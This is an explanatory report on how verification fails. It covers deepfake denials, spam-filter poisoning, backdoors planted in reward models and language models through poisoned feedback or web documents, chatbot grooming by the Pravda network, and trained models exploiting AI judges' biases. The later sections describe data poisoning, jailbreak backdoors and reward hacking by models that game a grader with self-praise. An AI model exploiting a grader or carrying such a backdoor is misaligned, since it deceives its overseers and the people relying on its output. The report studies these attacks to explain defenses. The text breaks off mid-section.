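Accusers can also choose which detector to cite. In NewsGuard's test, at least one tool disagreed with the others on 35 of the 45 images. Someone who ran the 15 untouched photographs through all five tools would have found at least one "AI-generated" verdict for six or more of them, and could have posted that verdict without mentioning the other results. If five detectors each wrongly flagged only 5% of genuine pictures, and their errors were independent, about 23% of genuine pictures would still be flagged by at least one detector.

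The accuser risks little, because they can say they only reported what the tool showed. The photographer has to answer the accusation. Kouchari wrote that even raw photographs and hundreds of other proofs would not convince his accusers, and he later deleted his reply.

The paradox about better detectors also applies to false flags. A more accurate detector gives a deceiver fewer errors to choose from, but each one is more persuasive. Hive was one of the two tools that flagged none of NewsGuard's genuine photographs, which makes its 96.9% score for the Netanyahu video harder to dismiss.

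## The liar's dividend: denying real evidence because fakes exist

The people who attacked those war photographs offered a detector's score or a colored heatmap as evidence. Someone caught on camera can call the recording fake without offering any evidence. Chesney and Citron (2019), in *Deep Fakes*, named the benefit of doing so the liar's dividend. Because viewers know that software can fabricate a convincing video, they are more willing to believe that a real one is fake.

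This has an awkward consequence. Teaching the public about deepfakes makes people more careful about false videos but also more doubtful of true ones, so Chesney and Citron expect the dividend to grow as the teaching succeeds. The liar doesn't have to fool a verifier or make a fake. (A liar could also produce a doctored recording as a false alibi, but they consider that riskier, because somebody may expose it.)

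The liar's dividend is the extra benefit that a denial brings because fakes exist. People denied true accusations long before deepfakes, and some of them got away with it, so to measure the dividend, researchers would need to compare the effect of claiming "that video is fake" with that of a plain "I didn't do it".

The liar's dividend is the benefit a particular person gains by claiming that real evidence is fake. This differs from general distrust, since someone who distrusts all news doubts real and invented scandals alike, whether or not anyone denies them. Widespread distrust probably does make the person's claim easier to believe.

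WITNESS, which helps people document human rights abuses on video, considers such denials a dominant threat in the conflicts it follows (*Reclaiming trust together*, 2026). Poynter's *The real threat of AI is the collapse of trust* adds that politicians and even police have learned to dismiss real pictures as fake. Neither source gives a count of such denials. Researchers have turned to experiments to find out whether they work.

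### Spreading uncertainty and rallying supporters

The main evidence comes from *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2025) and its supporting material. The paper distinguishes two ways a false claim of fakery could help a politician.

A politician can use the existence of fakes to spread uncertainty about real evidence. In 2017 Spain's foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, responded to pictures of police violence in Catalonia by saying he had seen fake photographs dating from 2012. Voters who can't tell what happened may decide not to blame anyone.

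The politician can also rally supporters against an enemy. Jim Fouts, an American mayor, called recordings of his offensive remarks phony and accused his opponents of using them to hijack a Martin Luther King Day ceremony. Experts had confirmed the recordings were real. A claim like this gives supporters a reason to stay loyal, even if they suspect the recording is genuine.

Schiff and colleagues wrote an uncertainty response and a rallying response for their experiments. Williamson gives sample wording for both in *How politicians’ claims of “fake news” undermine political accountability*. The first said that "you can't know what's true these days", and the second said that opponents "would say anything to hurt me".

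### Five experiments with American adults

The researchers ran five survey experiments in 2021 and 2022, with 15,287 American adults in total. Each participant read or watched a real story about offensive or embarrassing remarks by Jesse Jackson, John Murtha, Tim James or Todd Akin. Most then read a response that the researchers had written for the politician. Participants rated how willing they were to support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician. The researchers combined these four ratings into one measure of support.

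In four of the five studies, the comparison group saw no response from the politician. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much a false claim of misinformation raised support compared with no response. Political psychologists usually call 0.1 a small effect and 0.2 a medium one.

| Evidence of the scandal | Spreading uncertainty | Rallying supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Text, study 1 (February 2021) | 0.19 | 0.15 |
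| Text, study 4 (November 2022) | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Text, studies 1, 2, 4 and 5 combined | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Video, study 1 | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Video, study 4 | No significant effect | 0.14 |

Falsely dismissing a written report as misinformation increased support for the politician. In study 1, about 44% of people who saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32–34% of those who read a claim of misinformation. The rallying response raised support by 0.28 standard deviations in the politician's own party and, more surprisingly, by 0.17 in the opposing party. But opposing voters mostly moved from strong to milder opposition, so the lie probably won few of their votes.

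Whether people believed the lie is less clear. In studies 1, 2 and 4, the claims had no significant effect on belief in the story. Study 5 used a clearer question, whether the politician "really said" the words. When the politician stayed silent, 44% thought so, compared with 36% after the uncertainty response and 35% after the rallying one. The earlier question may have confused people, since "the story" could mean the scandal or the politician's account of it. Some voters may also like a politician who fights back, whatever they think of the evidence.

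Study 3 comes closest to measuring the dividend, because it compared the uncertainty response with both an apology and a plain denial. The claim of misinformation raised support by 0.10 standard deviations more than the apology did, but only 0.06 more than the plain denial, a gap that could easily be chance (p = 0.17). The experiment therefore doesn't show that mentioning misinformation adds anything to a plain denial. Schiff and colleagues note that plain denials may also work better now that everybody knows about fakes, in which case this comparison would understate the dividend.

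The claims did not significantly reduce trust in the media compared with silence. Trust was 0.12 standard deviations lower after a claim of misinformation than after an apology, but the apology may have raised trust by confirming that the press was right. Each participant saw only one or two claims, so the experiments cannot show how years of such claims would affect trust.

### Does the lie work against video?

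Schiff and colleagues suggest that the claims mostly failed against video because people find video hard to disbelieve. Grohmann, Halle and Appel, in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, think this conclusion is premature. In early 2024 they showed 182 people in Germany, most of them students, a genuine clip of an American state politician slurring a speech. Half saw Dade Phelan, a Texas Republican, and half saw Robin Comey, a Connecticut Democrat. The instructions said the politician was allegedly drunk. Participants then read either an apology or a false claim that the video was a deepfake.

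They rated the politician's leadership ability from 1 to 7. They also rated whether the video was technically manipulated, from 1 (it was not) through 4 (undecided) to 7 (it was).

| Average rating | After deepfake claim | After apology |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership, Phelan | 4.39 | 2.97 |
| Leadership, Comey | 4.07 | 3.01 |
| Video manipulated, Phelan | 5.21 | 4.09 |
| Video manipulated, Comey | 4.12 | 3.32 |

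The gap in leadership ratings is about one standard deviation, roughly ten times the advantage that a claim of misinformation had over an apology in Schiff and colleagues' results for text. The response made no significant difference to trust in the media, but an experiment this small could easily miss a drop like the one Schiff and colleagues found when they compared the same two responses.

Grohmann and colleagues offer two reasons for the different results on video. Participants in the American studies found half of the clips somewhat familiar, and people tend to believe what they have seen before. Awareness of deepfakes has also grown. In Schiff and colleagues' samples, the share of people who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% in February 2021 to 8% in November 2022.

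The choice of comparison group may matter more than either. The American video experiments compared a deepfake claim with silence, and the German one compared it with an apology. A politician who apologizes has confirmed the scandal, so a deepfake claim could easily do better than an apology but no better than silence. The German data fit this explanation. The belief that the video was manipulated accounted for only 0.20 points of the 1.22-point gap in leadership ratings, though that share may be too low because a single question is a rough measure of belief. Much of the remaining gap could come from the damage done by confessing.

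The same problem affects the finding that the claim discredited the video. An apology signals to viewers that the recording is real, so the ratings might differ because the claim raised suspicion, because the apology lowered it, or both. Only a comparison group in which Phelan said nothing could separate these effects. Still, viewers were suspicious to begin with, since even after Phelan's apology the average viewer was undecided about whether the video was manipulated.

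A politician caught on video seems to do better by claiming the video is a deepfake than by apologizing, but nobody has shown convincingly that this works better than saying nothing. The tests that compared the claim with silence are also old. Williamson reports that the researchers themselves caution that they ran these tests before generative AI became popular. A repeat today could well find a larger effect. It should use unfamiliar videos and include all four responses: silence, an apology, a plain denial and a deepfake claim.

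### Synthetic doubt in court

Judges examine evidence more carefully than survey participants do, but a false claim of fakery can help a defendant even if no judge believes it. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (Dashti, 2026) uses the term "synthetic doubt" for an objection that a digital exhibit may be AI-generated or AI-manipulated. The article is about the International Criminal Court (ICC), which increasingly relies on phone videos and social media posts. The court's 2017 arrest warrant for Mahmoud Al-Werfalli, for example, drew on social media videos of alleged executions in Libya. No ICC chamber has yet ruled on a fully developed synthetic doubt objection.

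Synthetic doubt is the suspicion that a recording may be fake. It differs from reasonable doubt, which concerns whether the whole case proves guilt, so a court can give one video little weight and still convict. Synthetic doubt can affect more evidence than older disputes over forged documents did, because a lawyer can raise it against almost any recording.

It takes almost no effort to say that a video might be fake, but answering the objection may require the original file, platform records, laboratory analysis and an expert witness. The objection can therefore delay a trial or use up the other side's budget, and it gives people outside the courtroom a reason to dismiss the evidence.

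If prosecutors had to authenticate every file forensically because AI exists, courts would lose much of the evidence from war zones, where originals and metadata often disappear. But requiring the accused to prove that a video was fake would violate the court's own statute, which puts the burden of proof on the prosecutor and forbids any "onus of rebuttal" on the accused. The accused may also have no access to the original file.

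Dashti proposes a procedure between these extremes:

1. The side that offers the video explains where it came from and how investigators preserved it, in more detail if the case depends on it.
2. The side that objects gives a concrete reason to doubt this particular video, such as inconsistent metadata, a missing original or a detector alert about a specific segment. "Videos can be deepfaked" is not enough.
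3. The judges choose a proportionate response, such as ordering disclosure, hearing an expert or giving the video less weight. They exclude it only in exceptional cases.

The main objection is that step 2 in effect places a burden on the accused. Dashti answers that the accused only has to give a reason, and that failing to give one doesn't establish that the video is real. The prosecutor must still prove guilt, and the defense can still argue that the video deserves little weight. The court already requires the defense to give notice of an alibi, and that doesn't make the accused prove innocence. Dashti concedes that step 2 would come close to a forbidden burden if the accused had to produce expert evidence before getting a hearing.

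A very good fake is a harder problem because it may contain no flaw to point to. Dashti's list of acceptable reasons includes a lack of corroboration for a central exhibit, so a falsely accused person could still get a closer review. But a guilty person could give the same reason if only one witness filmed the crime. The procedure filters out denials made without an acceptable reason, but judges still have to decide the difficult cases.

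### Can a trusted verifier shrink the dividend?

Fact-checkers are also verifiers, because readers use their verdicts instead of investigating for themselves. In study 2, Schiff and colleagues showed some participants the politician's false claim, followed by a nonpartisan fact-checking organization's statement that the politician had made the remarks as reported. The claim alone raised support by 0.077 standard deviations. With the fact-check, support was 0.012 standard deviations below the silent group's.

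The fact-check therefore removed the gain, which was small and only marginally significant in this study. In real disputes, the politician can respond, and many voters will never see the fact-check. Fewer than 2% of participants clicked on the further resources the researchers offered.

Labels on the videos themselves may also help. Tenhundfeld, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker*, showed 204 people about 50 short clips of Joe Biden, each correctly labeled as real or a deepfake. Participants later remembered 93.8% of the deepfakes as fake and 84.2% of the real clips as real. They were therefore wrong more often about real clips, and that kind of mistake helps a liar who wants to dismiss real footage as fake. The experiment shows that people remember labels, but nobody in it disputed them, so it doesn't show whether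 people would still believe a label after someone denied it.

A signed record should rebut a false denial better than a label does. If a camera signed a photograph at the moment of capture, the person in the picture can't just say that AI made it. They have to claim that somebody stole the key, tampered with the camera or staged the scene, and investigators can check such claims. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) recommends introducing signing first where authenticity matters most, including election information and legal evidence, and argues that provenance can raise confidence in verified material even though most of the internet will remain unverified.

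A verifier's known failures, however, give a liar a specific excuse, which is better than a vague denial. If a Nikon Z6 III signs a genuine photograph that embarrasses someone, that person can now point out that the same model once signed an AI-generated image of a pug. A detector that wrongly flags a real video can also provide the kind of concrete reason that Dashti's second step requires. Such an excuse may not help a liar for long in court, because an expert can test it more easily than a general appeal to the existence of deepfakes, but few people on social media will wait for the test.

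### What a missing signature should tell a viewer

Signatures protect only the pictures that have them, and WITNESS has worried about unsigned pictures for years. Its *Ticks or it didn't happen* (2019) warned that verified capture might leave behind people with older or unusual devices. Its *Tomorrow's Great Digital Divide* (2025) describes a future in which courts dismiss evidence of abuses because it lacks cryptographic metadata.

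How much suspicion an unsigned photograph deserves depends on how many real photographs are signed. Suppose that half of 1,000 disputed photographs are real, half are fake, and no fake has a valid signature. An unsigned photograph is then more likely to be fake if most of the real ones are signed than if few are.

| Real photographs with a signature | Unsigned real | Unsigned fake | Chance that an unsigned photograph is real |
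|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 475 | 500 | 49% |
| 80% | 100 | 500 | 17% |

Before looking for a signature, a viewer should put the chance that a photograph is real at 50%. A missing signature barely changes that chance if only 5% of real photographs are signed, but it is strong evidence of a fake if 80% are. In general, a missing signature multiplies the odds that the photograph is real by 1 − s, where s is the share of real photographs that are signed.

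Other evidence can outweigh a missing signature. If a second video and a satellite image have already made a photograph 95% likely to be real, the odds are 19 to 1. If 80% of real photographs are signed and no fakes are, a missing signature lowers those odds to 3.8 to 1, which is still a 79% chance that the photograph is real.

Widespread signing would make real photographs more credible on average. If a viewer trusted every signature and reasoned as in the table, their average confidence that a real photograph was real would rise from 51% to 83% as signing rose from 5% to 80%. But their confidence in unsigned real photographs would fall from 49% to 17%, and a liar would naturally focus on denying those.

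The value of s should be the signing rate for pictures like the one in dispute, which may be far below the overall rate. Suppose 80% of all real photographs are signed, but only 5% of those that protesters take on old phones. With the same mix of real and fake, an unsigned protest picture has a 49% chance of being real. A viewer who uses the overall rate will estimate 17%, and this error helps a government that wants to deny the picture.

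Some witnesses also have good reasons not to sign. WITNESS warns that signed records can contain identifying information, such as a device number, and that governments could require people to attach their names. It recommends recording how a picture was made, not who made it. Even when witnesses do sign, many social media platforms strip out the metadata and signatures, according to Tech Policy Press' *What it now takes to establish a fact*. If 80% of real photographs started with a signature and platforms removed nine in ten of those signatures, only 8% would still have one, and an unsigned picture would again have a 48% chance of being real.

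Viewers probably won't make these adjustments themselves. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a user study of AI labels, participants relied on whether a post had a label when judging if it was true, and unlabeled AI images misled them more often. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) cites earlier work in which putting warnings on some items made the others more believable, even after researchers explained how they chose which items to label. Both findings concern warning labels. If people read missing marks of authenticity the same way, they will treat unsigned pictures as fakes, and a notice explaining that many real pictures are unsigned may not stop them.

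Dashti's rule for judges is closer to the calculation above. Under it, a missing credential is ordinarily neutral, especially for old, reposted or war-zone footage. It matters only if the picture should reasonably have had one, or if there is evidence that someone removed it.

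## Poisoning: corrupting what a verifier learns from

Poisoning means corrupting the data or sources a verifier learns from or draws its answers from, so that it later gives a wrong verdict on an item nobody has altered. The attacks described so far mostly leave the verifier unchanged and instead alter the item it examines or exploit how people read the result.

What an attacker can corrupt depends on where the verifier gets its information. A spam filter or content detector learns from labelled examples. A reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers, so a dishonest annotator can corrupt it by picking the worse answers. A fact-checking chatbot usually searches the web, where anyone can publish false pages for it to find.

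A verifier is especially vulnerable to poisoning if it learns from the people it judges. Suppose a company sells an essay detector, lets students appeal its decisions, and trains the next version on essays from successful appeals as examples of human writing. Students who win appeals for AI-written essays teach the detector to pass similar ones. The company could stop updating the detector, but it would become worse at detecting writing from new AI models.

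Text from before chatbots became popular is safer training data for an AI detector, because few people then had a reason to plant examples. But human writing changes, so the detector also needs recent examples, which are harder to trust because some are AI text under a person's name.

### Spam filters that learned from spammers

Spam filters had this problem long before AI detectors did. They have to keep learning because spam keeps changing, and they learn from incoming mail, which anyone can send. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues tested the consequences on SpamBayes, a popular free filter, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008).

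The attacker wants the spam filter to block genuine mail. A user who keeps finding real messages in the spam folder may switch the filter off, and then all the spam gets through.

SpamBayes gives each word a score between 0 (typical of genuine mail) and 1 (typical of spam), then combines the scores of the most telling words in a message. Before an adjustment for rare words, the score is

s / (s + h)

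where s is the share of spam messages that contain the word and h is the share of genuine messages that do.

Suppose a mailbox holds 5,000 spam messages and 5,000 genuine ones. The word "quarterly" appears in two of the spam messages and 20 of the genuine ones, so its spam score is 0.09. An attacker then sends 101 messages containing a large part of the English vocabulary, and the user marks them all as spam. "Quarterly" now appears in 103 of 5,101 spam messages, and its score rises to 0.83. The scores of common words change much less. A word that was in 100 spam messages and 1,000 genuine ones before the attack would see its score rise only from 0.09 to 0.16.

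Every label in this example is correct, so checking the labels would not reveal the attack. In the experiments, attack messages that made up 1% of the training mail caused SpamBayes to misclassify 36% of genuine messages. But the attack messages were so long that when they made up 2% of the training mail, they contained about six times as many words as all the other mail combined, which would be easy to notice.

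A narrower attack targets one expected message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. When the attacker sent 300 messages and correctly guessed 30% of the words in the target message, the filter's classification of that message changed in 60% of cases.

Nelson and colleagues also tested a defense that checks each message before the filter learns from it. They trained small filters with and without the message, and rejected the message if including it made the filters misclassify many more genuine emails. This defense caught every message from the broad attack and rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. It failed against the narrow attack because the damage appears only when the targeted email arrives, and the test mail contains nothing like that email.

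### Dishonest annotators

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) studied what a dishonest annotator could do to a reward model. They simulated the attack on a public set of comparisons in which people had chosen the less harmful of two answers. In a small share of these, they added a secret word to the prompt and reversed the choice. They aimed to create a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when a trigger is present.

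The table gives results for the smaller of the two reward models. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model scored the safer answer higher.

| Comparisons poisoned | Accuracy without the secret word | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% |

Without the secret word, the poisoned models were as accurate as the clean one, so an ordinary benchmark would not reveal the poisoning. When the word was present, poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons (212 of them) was enough to make the model less accurate than guessing. Poisoning 5% brought its accuracy close to the roughly 26% that a model would score if it reversed every verdict.

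The attack was much less effective against a chatbot trained with the reward model. The chatbot gave harmful answers on command only after the researchers had poisoned about 5% of the comparisons, or roughly 2,100. For an attack on a single topic, 3% was enough. If 200 annotators did equal amounts of work, one of them could supply the 0.5% that corrupts the reward model, but ten would have to cooperate to reach 5%. Rando and Tramèr think this much poisoning may be impractical.

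The attack also assumes that the same person writes a prompt and ranks the answers, and that nobody checks the rankings. Having a second person rank the answers would take away much of the attacker's control. Screening out harmful prompts would not work, because developers collect this data to teach the model how to handle such prompts.

The 0.5% figure matters more to someone who uses a reward model directly as a grader, because no second stage of training weakens the attack. But the secret word was in the prompt, so a person who submits only answers could not use this version of the attack.

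### The 250-document result

AI judges and monitors usually start as general language models, which learn from enormous amounts of public web text. Someone who plants documents on the web might therefore affect verifiers that don't yet exist.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that more training text did not dilute the effect of poisoned samples in language models. Their paper, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, came from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. More text would protect the spam filter, since the same 101 attack messages in a mailbox ten times as large would raise the score of "quarterly" only to 0.38.

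The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Larger models received more text, as is normal, so the largest received over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 documents through this text, designed to make the model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. The attack failed with 100 documents and worked with 250 at every model size.

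Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker needs a fixed share of the text, such as 0.1%. For this model, 0.1% would be about 155,000 documents of the same length.

The pattern also held in fine-tuning, the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. The researchers taught a chatbot to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. A given number of poisoned examples worked about as well among 100,000 clean examples as among 1,000.

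This seems to contradict Rando and Tramèr, who concluded that the share of poisoned data matters more than the number of poisoned examples. They based this on a run in which two passes over data with 3% poisoning produced a weaker backdoor than one pass at 5%, even though the two passes included more poisoned prompts in total. They did not run the more direct test, which is to add clean data while keeping the number of poisoned comparisons fixed. Souly and colleagues did, but not for preference labels, so it is still unclear whether 2,100 poisoned comparisons would be enough in a much larger dataset.

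The 250-document result falls well short of demonstrating a working attack on a verifier. Producing gibberish is a simple behavior, and a backdoor that makes an AI judge pass bad work might need more examples. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their backdoors survive the safety training that companies give a finished model. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect. The largest model tested was also far smaller than today's leading ones.

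None of these experiments attacked a commercial content detector or a reward model that a company uses for its own products. They show that such attacks are plausible, but not how often anyone attempts them.

### Chatbots and the Pravda network

An attacker can mislead a chatbot that searches the web without waiting for a company to train a new model. The best-known suspected attempt is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish claims from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The network publishes an estimated 3.6 million articles a year, but one of its English-language sites averaged only 955 visitors a month. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) concludes that the network's intended audience is AI. Researchers call this tactic "LLM grooming".

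NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims from the network. It used three prompts for each claim: a neutral question, a question that assumed the claim was true, and a request designed to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 33% repeated the false claim, 48% refuted it and 18% did neither. When asked why Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelensky had banned Truth Social, six of the ten chatbots repeated the false claim that he had. The app had never been available in Ukraine.

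The 33% figure probably overstates what ordinary users would see, because a third of the prompts were designed to elicit misinformation. NewsGuard also counted answers that repeated a claim but urged caution.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much lower rate in April 2025. They put 13 prompts to four chatbots, repeating each several times from Britain and Switzerland. Of 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four of those 34 used the citation to support the claim. But about a third of the other 30 presented the Pravda sites as one side of "conflicting reports", which gives them some credibility.

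The researchers think data voids, or topics with little reliable coverage, explain these citations better than grooming does. Five narrow prompts taken from NewsGuard produced 14 of the citations. The other 20 came from five of the researchers' own prompts, which closely matched obscure Pravda stories. Prompts about the three claims that reputable media had widely debunked produced none. The researchers argue that if grooming had worked, the chatbots would have cited Pravda in response to all kinds of prompts.

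The study is small, but it gives good reason to doubt that the network has much influence over answers on well-covered subjects. It is weaker evidence about intent. Someone trying to deceive chatbots would have most success on subjects nobody else had written about, so deliberate grooming could produce this pattern. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that people may create data voids artificially.

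The citations suggest that the false claims came from web search rather than training. One chatbot in NewsGuard's audit cited a Pravda article dated February 20, 2025, about two weeks before the audit came out. A model could hardly have learned about an article that recent in training. ISD, a research group that found Russian state-attributed sources in almost a fifth of chatbot answers, says limited access to data makes it impossible to tell whether grooming is happening on a large scale.

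Blocking the network's sites would help only partly because, as NewsGuard points out, new sites keep appearing and the same claims are available elsewhere. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* reports that Wikipedia contributors have used Pravda sites as sources, so a chatbot could pick up a claim from Wikipedia, a much more trustworthy source.

If data voids are the main problem, publishing reliable articles should improve the answers. Full Fact has some evidence of this improvement. From February 2026, its reporters asked versions of Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT about false claims just before publishing fact-checks of them, then asked again afterwards. They identified 39 major errors in the first five months. Some models later gave correct answers, often citing the new articles. For example, every model that had mistaken a fake picture of a Ryanair plane window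 for a real one got it right the second time. But at least one model was still wrong about five of the claims.

Full Fact doesn't say how many answers it checked, so readers can't calculate an error rate from the 39 errors. Google objected that the test used outdated models through a developer channel, and said its website consistently debunked the same claims. OpenAI also said the test did not reflect the normal ChatGPT experience, partly because some prompts linked to social media posts instead of including the pictures.

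Bad sources can mislead a verifier even when nobody is trying to deceive it. Full Fact's *Google Lens’s AI overviews shared misleading information about images* (2025) describes AI summaries that repeated debunked claims about four videos. One summary identified a crowded beach, apparently in Goa, as Dover in England, repeating a claim from social media posts about migrants. Google blamed its visual search results, which had matched the pictures to posts with false captions. The people who wrote those captions were presumably trying to fool other people, but the summary repeated their claim.

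### Flooding human fact-checkers

Human fact-checkers depend on tips, and a pro-Russian campaign has exploited this. CheckFirst's *Operation Overload*, published in June 2024, found that the campaign had targeted more than 800 organizations, including many newsrooms. The campaign had sent over 200 emails and nearly 2,400 tweets asking them to verify fabricated videos, screenshots and pictures of graffiti. It had also spread the fakes on social media and its own websites to make them look popular.

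The campaign tries to use up fact-checkers' time and get them to publicize the fakes by debunking them, but it doesn't corrupt their judgment. CheckFirst found more than 250 fact-checks that mentioned the campaign's material and concluded that the campaign had achieved its goals. That conclusion seems too strong, because a count of articles doesn't show what work the journalists had to drop or whether readers came to believe the claims. The articles may even have done some good by giving search engines and chatbots reliable information to find.

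The campaign continued, and CheckFirst later recorded over 700 more emails and nearly 600 pieces of fabricated content from September 2024 onwards. But it had much less effect on fact-checkers in Southeast Europe once they knew about it and had improved their digital security, according to SEE Check's *Operation Overload in SEE*. Fact-checkers routinely decide which requests deserve attention, and they can more easily ignore a campaign they already know about.

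### The Trivy security scanner

An attacker can also corrupt the verifier's own software. Trivy is a free scanner that developers use to check programs for known security flaws. On March 19, 2026, attackers used stolen credentials to publish a malicious version of Trivy. They also used them to change many existing links for automated scans so that they led to malicious code.

*Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), by Aqua Security, the company behind Trivy, traces the attack to a late-February break-in. The company replaced its credentials on March 1 but missed some, which let the attackers back in. It took about three hours to detect and contain the attack on March 19. During automated scans, the malicious code stole passwords and keys before the real scan ran, so users saw the results they expected.

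One victim was the European Commission, which received the compromised version through its normal software updates. CERT-EU (2026), the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, has high confidence that this is how attackers obtained a key to the Commission's cloud accounts. The Commission's security team received the first alerts five days later. The attackers took about 92 gigabytes of compressed data relating to the websites of up to 71 clients of the Commission's hosting service, and an extortion group published it. Hartman (2026) reports in *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* that the security firm Mandiant counted more than 1,000 affected cloud software environments in the wider campaign.

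The attackers wanted the access Trivy had and didn't need it to give a false verdict. Many organizations run the scanner automatically on systems that also hold valuable keys, so compromising this one trusted tool gave the attackers a way into many organizations at once.

Users can reduce this risk by specifying the exact code they want to run, so that nobody can quietly replace it. Aqua Security says its commercial product was unaffected because its developers adopt changes from the free version only after a delay and a security review, though a delay can also hold back urgent fixes. CERT-EU recommends giving the automated systems that run such tools only the permissions they need, which limits what an attacker can steal if a malicious update gets through.

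## Reward models and AI judges under optimization

A verifier can also fail when its software and data are intact and nobody is trying to fool it. Training a language model against a reward model or an AI judge reinforces answers that score highly, including those that score highly only because the grader made a mistake. Overoptimization occurs when training pushes the score so far that the quality it was meant to measure stops improving or gets worse. Reward hacking is a broader term for earning a high score without doing the task as intended.

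### How training finds a grader's mistakes

In a common training method, the model writes several answers to each question and the grader scores them. The training software then makes the model more likely to write answers like those that scored above average. This resembles an attack by someone who can query a detector, but it can happen on a huge scale. In one experiment described below, a full training run involved more than a million scored answers.

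Suppose a judge scores answers from 0 to 10 and mistakenly adds half a point to any answer that praises itself. At first only 1% of the model's answers do this, but they score slightly higher than they should, so training makes self-praise more common. Better medical advice might earn more than half a point, but it is much harder to learn.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted biases like this one in an AI judge by adding a bonus to its score whenever an answer contained a chosen feature: certain words, a particular format, phrases of blessing, or self-praise. They also recorded the score without the bonus to see when the two scores diverged. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on following instructions and answering health questions, which made eight combinations of task and bias.

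The model exploited the bonus in six of the eight cases. It never did in the other two, perhaps because it rarely produced the rewarded feature by chance. Exploiting the bonus could seriously harm performance. On HealthBench, a set of health conversations with grading criteria from physicians, the model scored 42.8 before any training, 47.4 after training without the bonus, and 36.1 after training with the self-praise bonus.

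The exploitation began as early as step 68 of training and as late as step 478. Wang, Hao and colleagues conclude that training finds a bias sooner when the favored feature tends to appear in good work. Their figures suggest a slightly different explanation, that a bias toward something harmless may be the easiest to exploit because nothing else in the score discourages it. The features exploited fastest were about equally common in good and bad answers at the start, while self-praise, the slowest, was more common in bad ones.

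### Why true quality rises and then falls

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI, provided the foundational measurements. Having people rate answers throughout training would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large reward model instead and treated its score as the true reward. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on its choices between pairs of answers, then optimized against a proxy and tracked the true reward.

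They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and the proxy picks the best. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's scores change the model itself. To measure how far either method had moved from the starting model, the researchers used the KL divergence. This is the average, over the new answers, of the logarithm of how much more likely each answer has become. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the true reward followed these formulas:

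- Best-of-n sampling: d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

α sets how much the true reward increases at first, and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. A simple example uses α = 1 and β = 0.1 in the best-of-n formula and assumes that the proxy score equals d.

| d | Proxy score | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 |

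The true reward peaks at d = 5. By d = 8 it is no better than it was at d = 2, and by d = 10 the whole gain has gone. The proxy score climbs throughout, so a developer who watched only that score would have no reason to stop. (The numbers are only an illustration. Reaching d = 5 by best-of-n sampling would mean choosing from about 200 billion answers, and the experiments stopped at 60,000, where d is about 3.2.)

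The true reward declines more slowly under reinforcement learning. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, it peaks at a d of about 2.7 and returns to zero at about 7.4. Whatever the values of α and β, it returns to zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance, compared with twice the peak distance for best-of-n sampling. The β values for the two methods are not comparable, because reinforcement learning moves much further from the starting model to achieve the same improvement.

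The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they remained more reliable under optimization. Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward for moving away from the starting model, but in these experiments the penalty did no more than stopping training early would have done.

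Retraining the proxy on fresh comparisons looks more promising. Under some simplifying assumptions, the reinforcement learning formula implies that splitting the training into k rounds, each with a new proxy, adds βd log k to the true reward. In the example above, two rounds instead of one would raise the true reward from 0 to about 2.6 at d = 7.4. The researchers derived this result but didn't test it.

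Later work supports the rise and fall more firmly than the exact formulas. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, and it treated GPT-4's preferences as the true reward. The reinforcement learning formula fitted well, but so did a quadratic curve, the shape of the best-of-n formula. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the original paper found no explicit law for how the amount of preference data affects the result.

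### Judges with similar test scores and opposite results

Developers often choose a judge by how well it agrees with trusted verdicts on a fixed set of answers. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies whether this agreement predicts what happens when the judge is used for training.

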